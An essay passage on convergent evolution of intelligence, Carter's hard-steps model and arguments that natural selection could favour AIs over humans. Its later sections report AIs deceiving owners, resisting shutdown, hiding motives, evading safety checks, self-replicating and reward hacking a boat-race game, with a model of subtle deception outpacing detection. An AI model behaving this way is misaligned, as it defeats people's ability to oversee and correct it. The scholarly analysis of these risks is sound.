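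Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* recounts how two anatomists had reached opposite conclusions about these regions. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that the circuits in the two regions were similar, and concluded that both groups had inherited them. Luis Puelles later found that the regions grow from different parts of the embryo's pallium, a part of the brain that all vertebrates have, and concluded that they had evolved independently.

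Three studies in *Science* in February 2025 combined the two approaches. Fernando García-Moreno and his team tracked developing neurons in chickens, mice and geckos. The finished circuits looked much alike, but they had formed at different times, in different orders and in different places. Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues compared the cells of the chicken's pallium with those of lizards and mice, and found that birds and mammals build similar circuits out of different types of neuron. In birds, neurons that start in different regions can mature into the same type. These findings are strong evidence that birds and mammals evolved their circuits for complex thought separately.

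Birds and mammals did, however, both inherit the pallium, along with the inhibitory neurons that damp and adjust signals. In the third study, Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and colleagues used deep learning to find stretches of DNA, shared by chickens, mice and humans, that influence the development of these regions. The case therefore lies between true convergence and Gouldian repetition. It suggests that clever animals would evolve again if evolution were replayed from the first land vertebrates, but it cannot show how likely a vertebrate brain was to evolve.

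Octopuses provide a test from a much earlier evolutionary split. Their last common ancestor with humans lived nearly 600 million years ago and probably had no brain. But it may already have had nerve cells, so even the evidence from octopuses cannot rule out Shulman's third interpretation.

Large brains also evolved several times within each group. A common measure is the encephalization quotient, an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body size. The common ancestor of whales and hippos had a quotient of about 0.5, and dolphins reach 4 to 5. Parrots and crows separately reached values similar to those of apes. Almost all of these increases occurred in the last 50 million years. Troodontids had the highest quotients of any dinosaurs outside the birds, close to those of ostriches and chickens.

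### Carter's hard steps

In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, the physicist Brandon Carter (1983) tried to learn something from the one date we have, that of our own evolution. He began with a coincidence. Evolution took about 4 billion years to produce us, and the Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion. These times agree to within a factor of about two, although biology and the physics of stars have nothing directly to do with each other.

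Let $T$ be the time for which a planet stays habitable. If intelligence typically evolves in much less time than $T$, we should have appeared early. If it typically takes about as long as $T$, two unrelated processes happen to take similar amounts of time. If it typically takes much longer, most planets never produce observers, and the few that do usually produce them after much of $T$ has passed. Carter chose the third possibility and concluded that civilizations are exceedingly rare.

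He modelled the delay as $n$ hard steps, each with an expected waiting time longer than $T$. The chance of completing one such step by time $t$ is roughly proportional to $t$, so the chance of completing all $n$ is proportional to $t^n$. On a planet where all of them happen within $T$, the probability that the last one happened by time $t$ is then

$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n$$

The last step comes on average at $nT/(n+1)$, which leaves $T/(n+1)$ before the planet becomes uninhabitable, the same as the average gap between successive steps. Each step is so unlikely that it is about equally likely to happen at any moment. On planets where all $n$ steps happen in time, the steps are therefore spread like $n$ points dropped at random on a line of length $T$, which cut the line into $n+1$ pieces with the same average length. On those planets, a step with an expected wait of a trillion years takes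 no longer, on average, than one with an expected wait of 100 billion, because observers exist only where both happened unusually fast.

With human beings appearing after 4.5 billion years, the model gives:

| Hard steps | Average gap if $T$ is 10 billion years | Chance of finishing by 4.5 billion | Average gap if $T$ is 5.5 billion years | Chance of finishing by 4.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
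| 1 | 5.0 billion | 45% | 2.8 billion | 82% |
| 2 | 3.3 billion | 20% | 1.8 billion | 67% |
| 3 | 2.5 billion | 9% | 1.4 billion | 55% |
| 5 | 1.7 billion | 2% | 0.9 billion | 37% |

Carter assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun shone steadily. He therefore allowed only one or two hard steps, perhaps the origin of the genetic code and the last great advance of the human brain. But newer models suggest that heat or a lack of carbon dioxide will end the biosphere, or at least land plants, in 1 to 1.9 billion years. The right-hand columns use the lower figure, under which five hard steps fit well.

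Mills and colleagues list the five most popular candidates as the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, close to the 0.9 billion in the table, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. Random points on a line are usually spaced less evenly than this. If the model is right, there is only a 10% chance that the longest of the four gaps between five steps will be no more than three times the shortest. Mills and colleagues nevertheless grant that the even spacing makes the model more plausible. The average gap fits the model better than the even spacing does, and the people who proposed the candidates already knew roughly when they had occurred.

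### Windows instead of steps

Carter wrote that it was hard to think why intelligence should have been greatly delayed if it was easy to evolve. In their 2025 reassessment, Mills and colleagues suggest a reason, that the Earth was unfit for the later steps for most of its history. The air held almost no oxygen until about 2.2 billion years ago, 52% of the way through the planet's history. Oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago, 91% of the way through.

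| | Oxygen needed, as a share of today's level |
|---|---|
| Origin of cells with a nucleus | 0.001% to 0.4% |
| Animals | Roughly 0.1% to 1% |
| Long-term human settlement | 53% to 59% |
| Open fires | About 88% |

If each step happened fairly soon after the environment allowed it, humans arrived late because the environment became suitable for them late, and no step had to be improbable. Oxygen cannot explain the timing of the first two candidate steps, which came before it. For these, Mills and colleagues suggest other conditions, such as the end of sterilising meteorite impacts and perhaps the cooling of the oceans, though early ocean temperatures are disputed.

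The candidate hard steps also seem to have happened only once, which the hard-steps model attributes to improbability. Mills and colleagues instead rely on Vermeij's argument about lost evidence and on the advantage of established competitors. Plants and algae descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same around 100 million years ago, though biologists had long regarded the earlier event as unique. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody today would suspect that the event had happened twice. A successful lineage can also destroy the conditions that allowed it to arise, as life did when it filled the air with oxygen.

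Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative works only if the rise of oxygen was also likely. They argue that it may have been only a matter of time once photosynthesis was releasing oxygen, but they accept that if it depended on luck, the hard steps would be geological instead of biological. The selection effect applies here too, because we could only have evolved on a planet where oxygen rose in time.

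Oxygen also does not explain the timing of large brains. The air had held enough oxygen for humans for more than 300 million years before brains like those of monkeys, dolphins and parrots appeared. Cooling does not seem to explain it either, since parrots and early monkeys evolved their larger brains in warm climates. A slow random spread away from small brains fits this delay better than the opening of an environmental window does, at least until someone identifies another condition that changed.

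Astronomers may be able to test part of the dispute with telescopes. If oxygen-rich atmospheres produced by life turn out to be common on Earth-like planets, then neither the origin of life nor photosynthesis was a hard step. If life is common but rarely produces such atmospheres, the most likely hard step is photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen. We would learn little from either result about the last step, from animals to people.

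### From clever animals to radio telescopes

That last step may require more than solving problems. Researchers have found tool use, planning, social learning and some sense of number in other animals, and Mills and colleagues doubt that any single ability separates us from them. As far as anyone knows, though, other species lack open-ended cumulative culture, in which each generation keeps the improvements of earlier ones and adds its own. New Caledonian crows may have a limited form of it, since the probes they cut from leaves differ between places in ways that look like successive modifications of an older design. Octopuses solve puzzles and carry coconut shells for shelter, but most live only a year or two and never meet their parents, so they usually don't pass on what they learn.

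The evidence from other lineages is much stronger for predicting that clever animals will evolve than for predicting that any will build radio telescopes. Problem-solving evolved independently in crows, dolphins and octopuses, but there is only one clear case of technology that keeps accumulating. We were bound to observe that case, however unlikely it was, because it is our own.

The timing of human intelligence is some evidence that the step to it was not a hard one. Monkeys and apes probably did not combine high intelligence, complex societies and learned tool use until about 25 million years ago. If the next step had been the last of five hard steps in a window of 5.5 billion years, the chance of completing it within 25 million years would have been only about 2%. This counts against Shulman's second interpretation, that the improbable step separates us from animals like crows and chimpanzees.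 But the calculation assumes that our ancestors had everything they needed 25 million years ago. If they still lacked something rare, such as a way of life that freed their hands, the waiting time began later, and the calculation leaves out a step that may itself have been improbable.

Neanderthals, who separated from our lineage more than 430,000 years ago, made composite tools and ornaments and used fire. We can learn little from them about how often other lineages would get that far, because they inherited large brains and toolmaking from the same recent ancestors as we did. We don't know whether they could have built a technological civilization, and our own species may have helped drive them extinct.

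Mayr applied the same kind of counting to human history. At least 20 civilizations have existed in the last 10,000 years, and only one developed radio. Sagan replied that the Aztecs might eventually have developed it if Europeans had not destroyed their civilization. Once one society has radio, others can copy it, so a second independent case is unlikely ever to arise on Earth.

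## Predictions that selection will replace humans with machines, 1863 to 2026

Some writers have used the theory of natural selection to predict what will come after human beings. In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter about machines under the name "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who later became a novelist.

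### Butler's machines and Moravec's robots

Butler, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, described machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing far faster than animals and plants. He wrote that watches had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day replace them. Some machines had rudimentary organs, such as the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which was left over from the broad base on which older pipes had stood. Usefulness to people played the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals. Butler predicted that machines would rule the world, which he called "simply a question of time", and would keep us much as we keep horses and dogs.

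The letter is partly a joke, and it ends with a demand that every machine be destroyed. It also raises a problem that later versions of the argument have to solve. If people keep whichever machines serve them best, selection should produce better servants, so the argument needs another reason for machines to become masters. Butler's reason was that people were growing dependent on machines, as more of them spent their lives tending machines every day. He also saw that machines could not reproduce without us. He wrote in one place that this work would always remain in human hands, and in another that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs because people would want them to. He gave no date for his prediction, so it could not be proved wrong.

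According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, Butler was one of at least three authors who wrote at length about evolving, self-reproducing machines in the twenty years after 1860.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected robots as intelligent as people to be common within fifty years, and thought that our DNA would then lose an evolutionary race to a new kind of competitor. He borrowed the idea of a genetic takeover from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had suggested that life began with clay crystals and that DNA later displaced them. Moravec worked out his dates by comparing the falling price of computing power with an estimate of how much computing a brain does. His timing therefore depended on a trend in engineering, and he used selection only to predict what would happen once the robots existed.

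*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* describes a meeting at which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. The essay objects that this can't happen unless computers learn to replicate without human help and keep getting better at it.

### Kelly and simultaneous invention

In *What Technology Wants* (2010), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, applied the argument from biological convergence to technology. If eyes evolved many times because selection repeatedly produced the same solution, then inventions that several people make independently may be just as hard to avoid. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed patent papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876. More than twenty people made some kind of incandescent lamp before Thomas Edison. In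 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently.

These cases are good evidence that the telephone did not depend on Bell, but weaker evidence that every technological civilization would have telephones, because Bell and Gray knew the same physics and worked with the same telegraph technology. Like the anoles of the Caribbean, they had nearly the same starting point. The list also leaves out inventions that only one person made, and possible inventions that nobody made. Kelly had more independent evidence that early technologies often appeared in a similar order on different continents.

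Kelly did not expect the details to repeat. In an essay that *Evolution of Brains and Computers* quotes, he described future AIs as "artificial aliens", which would share some traits of human thinking but have many that never evolved in us. If he is right, somebody was bound to invent AI, but it doesn't follow that AI will replace humans.

### Succession without selection

Some prominent technologists say that machines must succeed us, though mostly not because of natural selection. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2023 talk, "AI Succession", that people should prepare for the succession instead of resisting it. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that humanity has no common authority that could prevent it, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will in time gain the most resources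 and power. The last reason resembles selection, but Sutton described the change as a move from things that replicate to things that someone designs.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), who directs the Center for AI Safety, quotes the AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who takes comfort in what he sees as a grand scheme leading the universe towards higher complexity. Schmidhuber's view assumes that the trend is driven, which a rise in maximum complexity cannot establish. Even a correct forecast that machines will replace humans would not show that the replacement would be good. Hendrycks finds such views deeply alarming and points out that evolution also gave people an appetite for sugar and fat that now harms them.

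### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks bases his forecast on selection. He first argues that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. AI systems differ from one another, and people copy some more than others. New systems also resemble old ones, because developers modify earlier versions, imitate successful rivals, and reuse architectures and data even when they train a system from scratch.

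This premise is sound and should stay true as long as developers build on earlier work, but it predicts very little. Hendrycks lists ten things that meet the conditions, including languages, legal systems and car designs. Someone who knew only that car designs vary, inherit features and sell at different rates could not tell whether cars would become faster, safer or cheaper.

His next premise is that selection on AIs will be strong. He expects this if AIs adapt quickly, if there are many different ones, or if companies and countries compete intensely. A company that lets AIs make decisions without human approval may beat one that requires it. In a war, leaders might accept a 10% chance of losing control of their weapons if they were otherwise certain to lose. He also argues that competition has already made AI less safe. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat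 the world chess champion in 1997, but they later switched to deep learning, which performs better and is much harder to understand.

That history is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that they will reward the same traits for long. Hendrycks writes that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime, but how far ahead we can forecast depends on what counts as a generation. A type with a 5% advantage would take 47 years to go from 1% to 99% of the population if a generation lasts three months, and about eight days if it lasts an hour. Changes in laws, customers and technology would probably alter what succeeds several times in 47 years, but might not alter it at all in eight days. His forecast is therefore more plausible for AIs that copy and modify themselves quickly than for products that companies release a few times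 a year.

### Why selfish AIs might win

Hendrycks then argues that selection will favour selfish AIs, meaning AIs whose behaviour spreads their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. If one company tells its AI not to break the law, and another tells its AI only to avoid getting caught, the second AI has more options. It will therefore sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy it. An AI that merely seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful. An AI that is awkward to switch off will also tend to last longer.

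He considers whether the processes that produce altruism in animals might protect us. Reciprocity works only while both sides have something to offer, and he expects us to have little to offer far more capable AIs. Kin selection leads animals to help relatives because they share genes, but AIs would have much more in common with one another than with us. (He states the condition for kin selection backwards, since helping relatives spreads when relatedness exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit, but the error does not affect his conclusion.) Competition between groups would favour AIs that cooperate with each other, and humans might only slow such a group down.

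Hendrycks uses the word "selfish" too broadly, applying it both to an AI that takes over a task and leaves people jobless and to one that helps engineers build systems that are harder to understand. Under this definition, his prediction that AIs will be selfish is fairly likely to be right, but a spreadsheet program that replaced bookkeepers would already have fulfilled it. The prediction that AIs will deceive their owners and resist shutdown is much more specific. To support it, he would need evidence that these traits help AIs spread, even after people learn to look for them.

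Losing work is also different from dying out. Hendrycks treats automation as a sign that selection favours AIs over humans. When a company replaces its clerks with software, clerks make up less of its workforce, but the human population does not fall as a direct result. To replace humans as a species, AIs would have to take the land, energy or other resources that people need to live. His argument that they might do so depends on their becoming much more powerful than us and indifferent to our welfare, and we cannot establish either by comparing how well AIs and people do a job.

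Hendrycks does not think the outcome is inevitable. He proposes better training objectives, an "artificial conscience" that blocks harmful actions, tools for inspecting the inner workings of AIs, and regulation. He also suggests that groups of AIs might band together against any single AI that seeks too much power. Above all, he urges companies and countries to cooperate to remove the competitive pressure. His claim therefore depends on intense competition and inadequate safeguards. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates it more briefly and sounds less conditional, calling it an unfortunate truth that AIs "will simply be more fit than humans".

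### Cowen asks for a model

In the 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks had relied on verbal arguments when biology and economics have many formal models. Cowen wanted a model which assumed that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days, and that they can use contracts to reward AIs for good work, as employers do with staff. If AIs shirk completely, people may stop investing in them.

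Even a very simple model shows why the first assumption matters. Suppose that deceptive AIs perform better than honest ones by a fraction $a$, which would give them that much more reproductive success if nobody noticed the deception. In each generation, people detect and withdraw a fraction $d$ of the deceptive AIs and keep all the honest ones. The fitness of the deceptive type, relative to the honest type, is then

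$$w = (1+a)(1-d)$$

If deception improves performance by 20%, deceptive AIs will spread when people catch fewer than one in six of them per generation, and decline when people catch more. Hendrycks estimates neither the performance gain nor the share caught, so we cannot tell from his argument whether deceptive AIs will spread or decline.

### Domesticated and feral

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich made a related objection from biology. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that these are only minimal. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", in which each evolving population has a position along several dimensions. These include how faithfully traits pass from parent to offspring, how smooth the adaptive landscape is, and how far success depends on an individual's own features.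 Some populations are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution, and others barely qualify. Boudry and Friederich think AI development differs from the paradigm in several ways:

| | Typical evolution in the wild | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Mostly small and undirected | Often large, and planned by engineers |
| Inheritance | Mostly from one or two parents | From many sources, including competitors |
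| Selection | By an environment without foresight | By developers, customers and regulators |
| Reproduction | By the organisms themselves | Under human control |

Not all of these differences are reassuring. Bacteria also acquire genes from unrelated lineages, which helps antibiotic resistance spread. A harmful trait could spread in the same way if AI companies borrow each other's methods.

The stronger part of the argument concerns control over reproduction. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people decide which individuals breed, and feral if it has escaped that control. Many breeders have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, which has made many dogs docile. In the earlier example of a 5% advantage, reversing the advantage undid 94 generations of growth in another 94. Developers could likewise reverse the spread of a selfish type of AI by giving the advantage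 to its obedient rival.

Boudry and Friederich point out that domesticated does not mean safe. The traits that evolve depend on what the breeders want. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for killing.

Hendrycks had anticipated this objection, arguing that competition often forces people's choices, so there is little point in distinguishing artificial selection from natural selection. A developer who refuses to build the most profitable AI may lose to one who builds it. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can also reward safety. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and flying has become much safer. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security failures at Pan Am, the costs contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, with the help of strict regulation.

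These examples show that ruthless competition does not necessarily produce ruthless products. But customers may never find out that an AI has misled them, whereas plane crashes are widely reported. A market can reward safety only if buyers, or regulators acting for them, can tell which products are safe. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has more uses than aircraft and is harder to understand, but they see no reason why either difference should favour selfishness in particular. They compare AI developers with early plant breeders, who knew nothing about genes and occasionally bred poisonous potatoes by mistake.

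An AI that understood how people were choosing among AIs might also hide its motives. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would already have to be selfish, which is what selection was supposed to explain. A Darwinian explanation requires selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This criticism is fair, but it weakens the explanation more than the forecast, because a selfish motive could first appear for some other reason, perhaps as an accident of training, and selection could then preserve it if people failed to detect it.

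### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 two biologists and an AI researcher drew a similar distinction but were more worried. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) defines the term as AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment without that control.

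One example Boudry discusses in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* is Tierra, a world of digital organisms that compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, and so did parasites of those parasites, although nobody had selected for them. Tierra's programs ran in isolation from other computers, but they show that selection without a breeder can produce exploitation in software.

The three researchers think some current methods of AI development are moving towards an ecosystem. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of programs that write code. It picks one, uses a language model to produce a new version, and tests the result. Boudry objects that this is still breeding, because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which programs have descendants. People do choose the tests, but a test can reward something its designers never wanted. Hendrycks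 describes an AI that learned to get a high score in a boat-racing game by circling the same three targets without finishing the race.

They also disagree about what happens when there are many breeders. Anyone can copy and modify an AI whose developer has published its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and Müller and colleagues argue that this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that thousands of people bred dogs independently, and that their different tastes produced different kinds of dogs. Different tastes also make AIs less likely to converge on one type, but only for traits people disagree about. Dogs of most breeds tolerate people because nearly all owners wanted that. If nearly all users want AIs that seem helpful and finish tasks with little supervision, those traits could become common without anyone planning it.

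Another dispute is whether selecting AIs for intelligence will make them harder to control. Farmers selected cows for milk, which did not help cows escape, whereas Müller and colleagues expect people to select AIs for the abilities that have let humans control other species. Boudry points out that chess programs became far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But chess programs only choose moves on a board, so they are weak evidence about AIs that can write software, spend money and give instructions to other AIs.

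Both sides agree that feral AIs would be hard to eliminate, because imperfect control selects for whatever evades it. In the simple model above, suppose deception improves performance by 20%, and people catch 30% of a crude deceptive type in each generation but only 5% of a subtle type. The crude type has a fitness of 0.84 relative to honest AIs and dies out, but the subtle type has a fitness of 1.14. If the subtle type starts at 1% of the population, it will be as common as the honest type after about 35 generations, even though the safety checks caught most of the deception that developers saw at the start. This can happen when human breeders control reproduction as well as in the wild, so that control is not enough if the breeders can't see the trait they want to remove.

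Boudry thinks feral AIs would be more likely to lead to a long arms race than to the end of humanity. Decades of competition between computer viruses and antivirus software have not produced a permanent winner, and parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. The comparison with computer viruses is useful, though most of them do not mutate. Parasites are a weaker comparison because a parasite that kills all its hosts usually dies with them, whereas an AI that could obtain its own electricity and hardware would not need us. We may also underestimate how often parasites have destroyed their hosts, since we can study only the pairs that survived.

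### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed these objections into a commentary for the journal that had published the paper. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but called the claim that it was close "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered on 2 July that waiting for certainty would be reckless when the possible harm includes the collapse of society (*Reply to Boudry*, 2026). This argument for precautions would hold even if the danger were unlikely, so it doesn't make the forecast any more probable.

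They also argued that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, so testing may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if an AI fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing the failure. A 95% chance would take about 3 million tests. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that this carries some risk but notes that dog breeders also worked from behaviour and appearance, without understanding genes. However, a badly bred dog could harm only the people and animals near it, whereas one AI model may have millions of users.

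The most direct evidence of how close the danger is comes from experiments on copying. Müller and colleagues cite some in which AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which they broke into computers and copied themselves there. They say that evolution did not produce these abilities, but that the abilities could make an ecosystem scenario possible. The experiments partly undercut Butler's point that machines cannot reproduce without us, although an AI that copies its software still runs on chips and electricity that people supply. For the copies to evolve, they would also have to differ in heritable ways that affect how well they spread, and survive outside human control long enough for selection to act.

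Boudry and his critics also mean different things by deception. Boudry argues that when a moth's wings deceive a predator, more copies of the moth's genes survive. A language model that produces a deceptive sentence does not benefit in this way, because its future does not depend on whether the lie succeeds. He thinks such models imitate deceptive people without having any interests of their own. This is a reasonable argument against treating every lie by an AI as a product of selection. But if customers keep a model partly because its false answers please them, the feedback he describes in moths could begin, whether or not the model intends to deceive.

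Boudry nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. The original paper calls for tighter control, and a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says that the reproduction of AI systems must remain under centralized human control that is "absolute and complete". Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators will struggle to use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems unless someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Forecasters also need to agree on what to measure before they can say whether AI development is getting closer to an ecosystem.

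### Humans as the mitochondria

Machines might also merge with us instead of replacing us. Several times in the history of life, organisms that had reproduced separately became parts of a new individual, as when two microbes formed the ancestor of all cells with a nucleus. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) considers whether humans and AI could do the same, though he calls the analysis speculative.

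Rainey describes three routes. In the first, an AI that never reproduces could change which people have the most children, but the combination of human and AI would not evolve. In the second, AIs reproduce independently and form a partnership with humans, as separate species sometimes do. In the third, AI starts as a human tool that parents pass on to their children. If each child received a copy of the parents' AI, including what it had learned, children would inherit both human and AI traits, and selection could act on the combination.

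Companies might get there sooner. They compete, but they don't usually produce offspring that resemble them. Rainey suggests that if an AI held a company's routines, training and accumulated knowledge, the company's owners could copy the AI to a new place and hire people there to work with it. Competition might then favour the combinations of AI and staff that were copied most reliably, and the staff would keep their jobs only if they followed the AI's routines.

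Humans might not stay in charge of such a partnership. One of the two microbes gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that we could end up in the position of the mitochondria even though we built the AI. The comparison shows that starting a merger doesn't guarantee control of the result, but we can't use it to estimate how likely either partner is to end up in control.

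The routes also differ greatly in speed. If children inherited their parents' AI and it gave some families a steady 5% advantage in reproduction, those families would take about 4,700 years to grow from 1% to 99% of the population, at 25 years per generation. Children would have to keep inheriting AI this way for most of that time, though few technologies stay in use for even a century. Companies could copy themselves in months, but their owners, customers and governments could change what makes a company successful just as quickly.
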